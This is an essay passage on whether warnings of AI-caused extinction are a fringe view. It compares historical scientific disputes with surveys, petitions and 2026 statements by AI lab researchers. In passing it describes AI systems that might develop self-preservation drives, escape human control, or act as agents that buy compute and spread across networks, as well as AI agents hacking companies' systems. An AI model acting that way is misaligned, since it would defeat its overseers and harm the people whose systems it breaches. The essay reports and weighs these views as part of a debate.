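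The US Department of Energy reviewed the evidence for cold fusion twice. In 1989 a panel spent six months on it, visited six laboratories and found no convincing evidence of a nuclear process. Of 18 experiments that Greco counts from its report, 13 showed no excess heat. For the second review, published as *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004), the department asked 18 scientists to judge the work done since 1989. Their answers were less one-sided than cold fusion's reputation suggests. They split about evenly on whether some experiments produced excess power. On whether nuclear reactions were responsible, two-thirds of those who commented found the evidence inconclusive, one was convinced and the rest were "somewhat convinced".

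Two-thirds is well below the 95% rejection that would make a claim fringe. But the reviewers were few, they read material the proponents had selected, and someone who calls evidence inconclusive hasn't necessarily rejected the claim. The even split was also about heat, which a chemical reaction or a faulty measurement might explain. No reviewer recommended a dedicated federal programme, though nearly all thought agencies should consider good individual proposals.

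Cold fusion still had many researchers after years of isolation from mainstream science. In *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?*, Goodstein (1994) describes a conference in Hawaii with 250 scientists and more than 150 papers, but he calls the subject a "pariah field". Refereed journals almost never accepted its papers, and researchers seldom criticised one another because they felt under siege, so being fringe was probably making the work worse. In about 2004, perhaps several hundred people worldwide were still working on cold fusion, according to Physics Today's *DOE warms to cold fusion*.

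Schwinger is a poor example of a stubborn believer in cold fusion. He titled his first paper on it "Cold Fusion: A Hypothesis" and wanted it to suggest experiments. *Physical Review Letters* rejected the paper with what he called "contempt", and he resigned from the American Physical Society. In the memoir *My Years with Julian Schwinger* (2018), a former collaborator reports that Schwinger later began to doubt whether his theory was entirely correct. Cold fusion had one eminent founder and a few laureates who thought the idea deserved a hearing, but this did not amount to a split among the leaders of physics.

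### Psychical research

Psychical research came much closer to dividing the leaders of science. William Crookes, who discovered the element thallium and later became president of the Royal Society, tested the medium Daniel Dunglas Home in the early 1870s and reported a new "psychic force". Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, also believed in spirits, as did the radio pioneer Oliver Lodge. In 1882 a group of scholars founded the Society for Psychical Research in London to study such claims. Lilienfeld and colleagues list several Nobel laureates who took part in this kind of research. Lord Rayleigh served as the society's president, J. J. Thomson, who discovered the electron, was a member for 34 years, and Pierre Curie went to séances hoping to learn about magnetism.

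The opponents were just as distinguished. In 1853 Michael Faraday investigated table-turning, in which people sat with their hands on a table and believed that spirits were moving it. He put cards and rollers under their hands and showed that the sitters were pushing the table without knowing it. The biologist T. H. Huxley declined an invitation to investigate spirits, saying that even if the phenomena were genuine, they did not interest him. Psychologists had the best claim to be the relevant specialists, and most were hostile, but William James, the most famous psychologist in America, spent years studying one medium.

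This list makes the division look deeper than it was. The society held no collective opinions, so a member might be a convinced spiritualist or simply curious. Rayleigh and Thomson lent the subject respectability but endorsed few of its claims. The believers had made their names in physics, chemistry and natural history, where researchers don't have to guard against trickery by their subjects. In 1916 the photographer William Hope fooled Crookes with a picture that supposedly showed the spirit of Crookes's dead wife. Lodge, himself a believer, noticed that it was a double exposure copied from a wedding anniversary photograph, but Crookes still believed it was real.

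In the 1880s, hardly anyone had studied psychical research carefully and it wasn't clear who the relevant experts were, so it would have been wrong to say that nearly all of them had rejected it. It became fringe later, as its famous supporters died and younger scientists did not replace them. Nobody ever produced an effect that sceptics could reliably repeat, and by the middle of the twentieth century very few scientists outside the subject took it seriously.

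### Continental drift and the asteroid

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, and to similar rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Some very good geologists took his idea seriously, though histories often describe him as a lone outsider whom all the geologists laughed at. Arthur Holmes, the British pioneer of dating rocks by their radioactivity, suggested that heat inside the Earth drives slow currents in the mantle, the layer beneath the crust, and that these could carry the continents. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit went to South America in 1923 to compare its rocks with those at home and found them strikingly alike.

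Harold Jeffreys, the leading British geophysicist, rejected continental drift. Wegener had suggested that tides and the Earth's rotation might push the continents, and Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak. But his calculation refuted only Wegener's mechanism. It did not apply to the currents Holmes proposed, and it left the matching rocks unexplained.

Opinion also depended on where a geologist worked. Americans were the most hostile, and most speakers at a 1926 symposium in New York attacked the theory. Some of them objected less to the conclusion than to how Wegener had gathered facts to suit it. Geologists in South Africa and other southern countries were more sympathetic, partly because much of the best evidence was in their local rocks. In Switzerland, Émile Argand used drift to explain the Alps. An American student could have heard that no serious geologist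 believed in drift, even while du Toit was teaching it in Johannesburg. Worldwide, drift was probably a minority view rather than a fringe one.

New kinds of evidence settled the matter. Some rocks preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time they formed. In the 1950s, physicists including Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate best known for his work on cosmic rays, used this to work out that continents had moved. In the 1960s, magnetic stripes on the ocean floor showed that new crust was forming at mid-ocean ridges and spreading outward. By about 1968, most geologists had accepted plate tectonics, the theory that grew out of continental drift. Jeffreys still had not accepted it when he died in 1989.

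The claim that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs met less resistance. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two chemists reported that a thin layer of clay in Italy contained about 30 times the normal amount of iridium. Luis Alvarez had won a Nobel Prize for work on subatomic particles. Iridium is scarce in the Earth's crust but common in meteorites, and the clay dates from the time the dinosaurs disappeared. The Dutch palaeontologist Jan Smit independently reached the same conclusion.

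Many palaeontologists resisted the impact theory because they thought the fossils showed a gradual decline. Luis Alvarez also annoyed them by saying they were more like stamp collectors than scientists. Others, such as the geologist Charles Officer, blamed volcanoes. But leading journals published both sides from the start, and the theory made a testable prediction that the same layer would turn up around the world, which it did. In 1991 geologists identified a buried crater about 180 kilometres wide at Chicxulub in Mexico, and in 2010 an international panel endorsed the impact as the cause. Gerta Keller of Princeton still argues that volcanoes in India were the main cause. Scientists openly disputed the impact theory for about a decade, but it's hard to find a time when it was fringe.

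### Nuclear winter

In 1983 Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues warned in *Science* that a nuclear war could freeze much of the world. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for months. In their model, inland temperatures fell to −15 °C or lower, even in summer. In a companion paper, a group that included Sagan and the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

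Nobody could test this directly without a nuclear war, so researchers had to estimate how much would burn, how much soot it would make, how high the soot would rise and how long it would stay there before they could estimate the effect on the weather. A modest error at each step could change the result a great deal. The original model also treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no oceans to supply warmth. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that showed much milder cooling, more like autumn than winter.

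The split among well-known scientists over nuclear winter was partly political. Paul Crutzen, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, helped start the research by pointing out how much smoke a nuclear war would produce. Edward Teller, the physicist behind the American hydrogen bomb, attacked the warnings as exaggerated. Freeman Dyson wrote that he wanted to tear the theory apart as a scientist but believe it as a human being.

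Parts of the nuclear winter argument could be tested on other fires. When Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, Sagan warned that the smoke could affect the climate across much of Asia. The smoke stayed too low, and its effects were mostly regional. This counted against his judgment about oil fires, but burning cities might behave differently, and smoke from some large forest fires has since risen into the stratosphere. Decades later, modellers still disagreed about whether a regional nuclear war, such as one between India and Pakistan, would cool the whole planet. But nuclear winter was never fringe science. The US National Academy of Sciences studied it within two years of the first paper, and critics responded with better models.

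### One defender or a divided leadership

The table compares the seven cases by how experts and institutions treated each claim. It describes each case at the height of the argument because several looked quite different later.

| Claim | Leaders for | Leaders against | Specialists | Institutions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychic phenomena are real | Crookes, Lodge, Wallace | Faraday, Huxley | Few existed; most psychologists hostile | Its own society | Failed |
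| Fusion in a flask | Fleischmann; Schwinger and Lamb interested | Koonin, Lewis, Lederman | Nuclear physicists overwhelmingly against | Two government reviews, no special programme | Failed |
| Vitamin C treats cancer | Pauling | Moertel and others at Mayo | Nearly all against | Three clinical trials | Failed |
| HIV doesn't cause AIDS | Duesberg, Mullis | Most leading virologists | Nearly all against | Mbeki's panel in South Africa | Failed |
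| Continents move | Holmes, du Toit, Argand | Jeffreys | Split by region | Hostile in America, friendlier in the south | Won |
| An asteroid killed the dinosaurs | Luis and Walter Alvarez, Smit | Officer, Keller | Split for about a decade | Leading journals from the start | Won |
| Nuclear war brings a deep freeze | Sagan, Turco, Crutzen | Teller, Dyson | Agreed on cooling, split on its size | National academy study | Unsettled |

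Each of the failed claims had at least one eminent defender, so having one doesn't show that a claim is right, or that it isn't fringe. Such defenders are easy to find. If a field has 20 leaders, and each independently has a 5% chance of accepting some fringe claim, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance that five or more do is only about 0.3%. Real leaders talk to one another and share teachers, so five or more would accept the same fringe claim more often than that. But individual eccentricity is still a much less plausible explanation for support from a quarter of a field's leaders than for support from one laureate.

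Of the cases here, continental drift, the asteroid impact hypothesis and nuclear winter divided the leaders of their fields. The first two were eventually accepted, and the third still has some support. A split among leaders is better evidence that a field hasn't almost entirely rejected a claim than that the claim is likely to be true. Three cases are far too few to support the stronger conclusion, and psychical research shows that a long list of famous supporters can be misleading.

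### Nobel disease

Sceptics call the tendency of some laureates to adopt strange beliefs "Nobel disease". The label would be a convenient way to dismiss Hinton. Some of his critics already separate his prize from his warnings. The technology blog Disconnect, for example, describes his view of AI as "very unhelpful" for dealing with the technology's harms to workers and society.

It is doubtful that "Nobel disease" exists. In *Nobelprissjukan* (2020), published in the Swedish sceptics' magazine *Folkvett*, Hansson counted 16 cases in an earlier article by Lilienfeld's group. He points out that this is only 2.7% of the roughly 600 people who have won a science Nobel, which isn't much considering how common such ideas are in the general population. The group's 2021 chapter names 21 laureates, which raises the figure to about 3.5%. Lilienfeld and colleagues say it is unknown whether laureates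 are more prone to weird ideas than other scientists. They conclude only that great intelligence gives little protection against such ideas.

They argue that this happens because critical thinking depends on knowledge of the subject. Someone who reasons superbly about crystals may not recognise a good medical experiment, just as Michael Jordan was a mediocre baseball player. Many of their cases fit this explanation. William Shockley, who helped invent the transistor, made sweeping claims about race and intelligence. Nikolaas Tinbergen won his prize for studying animal behaviour, then said that parents could cure autism by holding their children for long periods. Brian Josephson, who had worked on superconductors, later argued that telepathy is real.

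Leaving one's field is an imperfect warning sign, though. Luis Alvarez knew little about fossils and Blackett wasn't a geologist, but both were right. Having a geologist for a son may have helped Alvarez. Duesberg was wrong even though he stayed in his own field. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz, who also appears on the group's list, won his Nobel for the lobotomy itself.

The group's definition also means the diagnosis can't settle Hinton's case. An idea counts only if it is highly implausible given scientific knowledge, virtually all experts reject it, and it rests mostly on anecdotes or uncorroborated evidence. The laureate must also have held it with considerable conviction for much of their career. A critic would therefore first have to show that nearly all experts reject the extinction warnings, and the diagnosis would then add nothing. The group doesn't always follow its own criteria.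 It lists Schwinger, although he took up cold fusion near the end of his life, called it a hypothesis and came to have doubts.

Hinton doesn't fit the usual story very well. He began his public warnings in 2023, a year before he won the Nobel Prize (Fortune, *AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield win Nobel Prize for physics*, 2024), so the prize can't have given him the idea, though it did give him a bigger audience. A critic could reply that he had been famous since at least the Turing Award, and that fame itself does the damage. But Hopfield, the physicist who shared the Nobel with him, has also warned that their discoveries carry profound risk (Lichtenberg, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, 2026).

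Hinton has also stayed with his own subject. In his *Banquet speech* (2024) at the Nobel ceremony, he praised what neural networks could do for productivity, then turned immediately to the dangers of their rapid progress. His prize was for physics, but he knows far more about AI. Tirrell's *With AI warning, Nobel winner joins ranks of laureates who’ve cautioned* puts him in a different tradition, that of laureates who warned about their own work, which also includes Alexander Fleming. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, Fleming correctly warned that people who took too little penicillin would breed resistant bacteria.

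Hinton's expertise, however, covers only part of his argument. How neural networks learn, and whether they might pick up goals that nobody intended, are questions about the systems he studied for fifty years. But he is outside his field when he discusses governments and viruses, and a prize for work on neural networks is not evidence of good judgment on those subjects. The comparison with Pauling is therefore weakest for the early steps of his argument and gets stronger in the later steps that lead to extinction.

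After the Nobel announcement, some people who worry about AI risk discussed on a forum why they cared what Hinton thought. A commenter in *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* suggested that his concern is better evidence that worrying "isn't silly" than that it is correct. That seems like the right way to weigh his standing, at least for the parts of the argument he knows well.

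### The cases people remember

This evidence doesn't show how often fringe claims split a field's leaders. Hansson's percentage is of laureates, not claims, and the seven cases are in the table because they are famous. A claim often becomes famous because somebody eminent backed it. The Los Angeles Times compared cold fusion with N-rays, a supposed new radiation, and polywater, a supposed new form of water. Each of those also had a respected scientist behind it, and few people would remember either if an unknown chemist had announced it.

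Selective memory could badly distort the picture. Imagine 1,000 fringe claims, of which 20 have an eminent defender. If historians remember 15 of those 20 and only 15 of the other 980, half of the remembered claims will have an eminent defender, although the true share is 2%. Successes are over-represented too, because textbook writers have reason to tell the story of continental drift but not that of a failed theory of mountain-building that a few good geologists liked in 1925.

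A systematic count would need a list of claims chosen without regard to how they turned out, such as everything that referees at a few leading journals rejected as absurd in a given decade. It would also need to record who the leaders were at the time, because once people know that the continents move, it is easy to remember Holmes as more central, and Jeffreys as more isolated, than either was in 1930.

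## Does the rest of the field divide in the same way?

Four people are a tiny sample of a field with tens of thousands of researchers, and even among famous researchers the split depends on whom you count. Two of the three 2018 Turing laureates are worried and one is not. Adding Ng makes it two to two, but several other people have about as good a claim to be included as he does.

Ilya Sutskever was one of the two students who entered the ImageNet contest with Hinton in 2012, and he later became OpenAI's chief scientist. In July 2023 he and his colleague Jan Leike wrote in an OpenAI announcement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, is also worried, although he didn't make his name in deep learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory developed a type of network that companies used for years in speech recognition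 and translation, has long dismissed such fears. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, doesn't fit clearly on either side. He accepts a good deal of what alarms Hinton, and expects AI to succeed humans as the most intelligent beings on Earth, but he isn't alarmed and thinks people should prepare for this instead of resisting it.

Adding Sutskever and Russell to the original four makes the split four worried to two unworried. Adding Schmidhuber and Sutton instead makes it two to four, if Sutton counts as unworried, and including all eight makes it four to four. Someone with a case to make can therefore put the worried share of the leaders anywhere from a third to two-thirds by choosing the names. None of these lists comes close to agreement either way. Eight people's views reveal little about what the researchers who write most of the papers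 think, but there are surveys of those researchers.

### The 2023 survey

The most widely quoted figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. For its third poll, in autumn 2023, it invited about 20,000 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 (about 14%) replied. Half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

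This survey is now dated, because the respondents answered within a year of ChatGPT's release and long before AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems. Together, they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in a similar poll only a year before. The forecast moved that far in one year, so researchers' views may have changed a lot in the three years since the survey.

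The 5% covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction. A researcher who expected AI to take control but leave everybody alive could therefore give a high number while thinking extinction very unlikely. This makes the figure closer to an estimate of permanent loss of control than of everyone's death.

The answers also depended on the question's wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. One version asked about future AI advances in general, and another only about disasters that happen because people can't control advanced AI. The second event is narrower, so it can't be more likely than the first, yet the people asked about it gave a higher median answer, 10% against 5%. Different people answered each version, but mentioning a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine. Although the median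 doubled, that difference is small next to the millionfold gap between Hinton and Ng.

Scientific American reports that some researchers object to asking people for the probability of extinction because, they say, the question promotes the idea that extinction is a real possibility. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey. If many others declined for the same reason, the survey missed the people most likely to answer "zero".

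With the wording that drew the lower answers, 38% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If all of the roughly 17,000 people who ignored the invitation would have put it below 10%, the share among all invited researchers would be about 5%. If they would all have put it at 10% or more, the share would be about 91%. Both assumptions are extreme, and the true share is surely well inside that range. But even the lower figure leaves the worried minority at roughly the size where Vickers's 95% line falls, and someone who puts the risk at 3% has not obviously rejected the warnings.

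A median can also describe a group in which hardly anyone holds the median view. If four of nine researchers put the risk at 0.1%, one at 5% and four at 30%, the median is 5%. A journalist could then report that the typical expert sees a modest risk, even though eight of the nine think it is either negligible or high. The 2023 answers showed some of this pattern, because most of the people who gave at least 5% gave at least 10%.

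Optimism and worry overlapped in the survey too. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so not all the optimists can be counted as allies of LeCun.

### Asking what worries them most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London criticise the practice of asking for extinction probabilities and argue that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate. They instead asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the thousands of replies by hand. One of the team summarises the result in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not".

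Tech Brew (2025) reports on a survey of 4,260 respondents, even larger than the one by AI Impacts. In it, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were about equal and only 9% saw more risks. Four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible, while 29% supported it.

These results are compatible with the 2023 survey because the two teams measured different things. An open question finds out what is on people's minds, so a researcher who puts extinction at 5% might still name disinformation, since she sees it every day. But a risk that researchers seldom mention unprompted can't be a leading concern for most of them, and someone who has never thought about extinction may write "5%" on a form simply because it sounds cautious. The London survey is good evidence that most AI researchers in 2024 didn't share Hinton's sense of urgency, but poor evidence that they agreed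 with Ng's estimate of one in ten million.

The respondents answered in the summer of 2024, before companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The paper came out almost two years later, so its date makes the opinions look more recent than they are.

### Two sets of beliefs

Neither survey explains why researchers disagree. Field (2025) tried to find out in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe) by asking people about the steps in the argument. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

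They rated their agreement with nine statements, including these:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to worry about | 42% |
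| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

The first and third percentages add up to 120%, so about a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks and that AI researchers should be concerned about them. That view is consistent, but the public quarrel between the pioneers tends to hide it. However, Field asked about catastrophe, not extinction, and he didn't ask how likely it was.

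Field finds that the answers form two clusters, one of people who see AI as a controllable tool and one of people who see it as an uncontrollable agent. People who think AIs will be tools without goals also tend to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will work. People who expect AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tend to think researchers should be concerned. The pioneers' disagreement is fairly similar, since LeCun and Bengio also differ mainly over goals and control.

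The two clusters are styles of thinking about AI more than opposing camps. Field linked two beliefs whenever the correlation between them was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Plenty of researchers must therefore hold some beliefs from each cluster.

### Do the calm know less?

Field's most striking finding is that many respondents knew little about ideas from AI safety, and those who knew less tended to worry less. He asked how familiar they were with several of these ideas, including instrumental convergence, the technical name for the idea behind Hinton's remark that control is a good subgoal. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always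 turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. If he is right, the opinions of AI researchers in general should count for less, because many of them dismiss an argument they don't know well. LeCun and Ng are familiar with the argument, so unfamiliarity can't explain their scepticism, but it might explain that of a researcher who works on, say, speeding up image recognition.

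The rival explanation is that worry comes first. People who find the danger plausible read about it and pick up the vocabulary, while those who find it silly don't. Similarly, people who can define "ascendant" and "trine" are more likely than average to believe in astrology, but that doesn't mean astronomers are underinformed. Either explanation would produce the same correlation.

Some evidence favours the rival explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was only −0.23. Part of it probably comes from the safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a safety fellowship he was on. The averages he gives for them are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. If those seven scored two points higher than everyone else on his five-point familiarity scale, they alone could account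 for more than half of the correlation.

Field also ran a small experiment. He randomly gave each participant one of four passages to read, including Russell's explanation of why AI goals might go wrong and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. If people were unworried because they didn't know the arguments, those who read Russell should have become more worried. Russell's passage was rated the most convincing, but opinions hardly changed in any group. The reading took only five minutes, and only 87 people got that far, so the experiment can't rule out that a longer education would change minds. It does count against the idea that one good explanation would persuade sceptics to agree with Hinton.

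In the same survey, the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic who concluded from this that understanding the systems makes people less afraid of them would be making the same leap from correlation to cause.

### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to survey the same experts repeatedly as AI changes. It has asked them about the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity. That threshold is over 800 million deaths, a catastrophe but far short of extinction.

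The experts' forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* imply that this risk is five times higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. In the rapid case, they attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Optimists and pessimists agreed that speed raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first. LeCun makes much the same argument when he compares AI with jet engines, but even people who accept that AI is a serious risk disagree about it.

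The panel is broader than the field of AI, however. Of the 277 experts who took part in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry. The other 157 were economists and staff of policy think tanks. That mix is sensible for a question that involves both software and government, but the panel's average doesn't represent the opinion of AI researchers.

The headline "AI experts fear extinction" could truthfully describe surveys with different results, depending on who was asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a survey of people who had volunteered to forecast AI benchmarks. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Epoch AI describes the typical forecaster as a junior AI professional with views that are common in the AI safety community.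 In the 2023 survey of published researchers, at most slightly more than half gave a chance that high, whichever version of the question they were asked.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on November 7 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development, and that unease is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners. Opinion may have shifted after the summer's hacks, but comparing this result with the four in ten who opposed the fastest possible development in 2024 doesn't establish that, because the samples differ and opposing top speed is not the same as wanting to slow down. Wanting a slowdown also doesn't imply a belief in extinction, since a researcher could want one because of cyberattacks or lost jobs and still think Hinton's 10% absurd.

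### Companies and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They wanted to learn how researchers reason and what they feel able to say to one another, which surveys with fixed answers can't capture. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at a frontier AI company, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other companies or nonprofits. The interviews were about AI that does AI research, which might lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last.

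Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason was that it would speed up every other danger. Nearly as many feared that laws and human understanding would fall behind. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself this way, although doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews, for example that computing power or data might run short.

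Those proportions are weak evidence of how the field as a whole divides. The team invited 182 people, looking for those who had published on self-improving AI, attended workshops on related subjects or been recommended by earlier participants. They deliberately included contrarians and don't claim to have measured a consensus. The interviews are useful mainly for the reasons people gave, especially their explanations for the gap between companies and universities.

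Everyone who worked at a frontier company had thought about these scenarios and said their colleagues discussed them regularly, with encouragement from their bosses. Many of the academics had barely considered them. One PhD student said anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people discuss the same ideas freely in Silicon Valley. A professor said academics are expected to be sceptical, and that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough."

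As late as 2025, some university departments treated the intelligence explosion roughly as a fringe claim, while researchers with the same training at companies a few miles away took it much more seriously. In the 1920s, a geologist's view of continental drift also depended partly on where she worked. Geologists in the Southern Hemisphere were sympathetic to the theory because they could see the best rock evidence. It is less clear that company researchers are sympathetic to the idea of an intelligence explosion because they have access to the most advanced AI.

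One former company researcher told the interviewers that people inside the companies had watched a series of confident objections turn out to be false. But participants pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptical participants added that investors reward companies for grand predictions. Any of these would produce the same gap in opinion between companies and universities. Miller's warning about agreement that a shared interest might explain applies to the companies here. It also applies to universities if, as one company researcher claimed, academics fear losing funding when they raise the subject.

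A professor from China said that people there mostly think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies care more about useful products. The interviewers treat this as speculative because it rests on very few people. It is still a reason to use the phrase "AI researchers" carefully, since much of the field works in China and hardly appears in the English-language debate.

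### What people have signed

Joint statements get more attention than surveys. The four best-known ones contain quite different requests, but journalists often treat a signature as a vote for the view that AI will kill everyone.

| Statement | Signers | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers, executives and others | That reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
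| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists, politicians, celebrities and members of the public | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies | US support for an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development |
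| Containment letter, October 2026 | About 400 scientists | A global organisation that would write rules for containing AI models with hacking ability and keep a record of failures |

The 2023 statement is the only one of the four that is mainly about extinction. It commits its signers to very little, since it contains no probability, date or proposed law. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sincerely sign it because the outcome would be so bad, but someone who agrees with Ng's figure couldn't, because a chance that small doesn't belong in the same category as nuclear war.

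The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, organised the 2025 statement, and Hinton and Bengio both signed. Its demands go much further than the first statement's, since several companies were openly trying to build what it would ban. But extinction is only one of the dangers it lists, along with economic obsolescence and loss of freedom. The long list of signers shows that the worry has spread beyond computer science, but it is no use for counting experts.

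*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the most interesting of the four as evidence about the field because its signers build the systems. They warned about loss of control, citing "a real risk" of AI development accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but did not use the word "extinction". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but wanted governments and companies to have the option, because a company that slows down alone will fall behind. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools for slowing down would be for use if it "ever becomes necessary".

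The signers include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Some went further than the statement in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed for the more tactical reason of making it common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. A sceptic like Ng might add that big companies have other reasons to like government-backed coordination.

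About a quarter of the signers withheld their names. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from July 28, has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Perhaps they feared for their careers, although that would be odd where their own chief executive had also signed. The companies involved employ many times more people than signed, and we don't know how many of the others disagreed, never saw the list or don't sign such things.

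Hinton and Bengio signed the October 2026 letter, whose demands Constantin summarises. It is the narrowest of the four. LeCun, who blames the Hugging Face hack on bad containment, could sign it without changing his views, so the list of signers doesn't reliably show who fears extinction.

Adding up the names on all four would also count many people more than once, including Hinton and Bengio. And a petition records only the people who agree. If 400 scientists sign a letter, that shows the view isn't confined to a handful of eccentrics, but not whether the signers are 40% of their field or 1%.

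### After Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days, some of his colleagues said publicly whether they agreed.

The most senior was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at Anthropic. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Many readers missed his qualification, which Common Dreams quotes, that "the risk from present models is low". His estimate depends on companies building far more capable systems within ten years, so anyone who expects this to take longer can accept most of his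 reasoning but reject the number.

Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said Coxon was right that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone. "It was literally my day job to think about how to stop that," he added. The press had already linked Coxon's warning to one about loss of control from Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board. Christiano was more specific this time. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, and wrote that "most people could die" if that happens. Most people dying would be the worst catastrophe in history, but Christiano's claim is still different from Hubinger's.

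Others talked about losing control of AI without mentioning extinction. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks like "autonomous digital corporations". He called a genuine loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

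At the end of the month Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released video testimonials from current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said it was anybody's guess whether AI would end in "curing cancer or losing every job or maybe all dead". The participants insisted that their fears were sincere and not marketing, according to a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

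It's hard to see why they would lie. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies, also accused them of exaggerating how difficult it is to slow down, which would not help their marketing. Anthropic did have a possible motive to warn about AI, since it was preparing to sell shares and some people took Hubinger's post for an advertisement. But it was also planning to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and companies usually put such warnings in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

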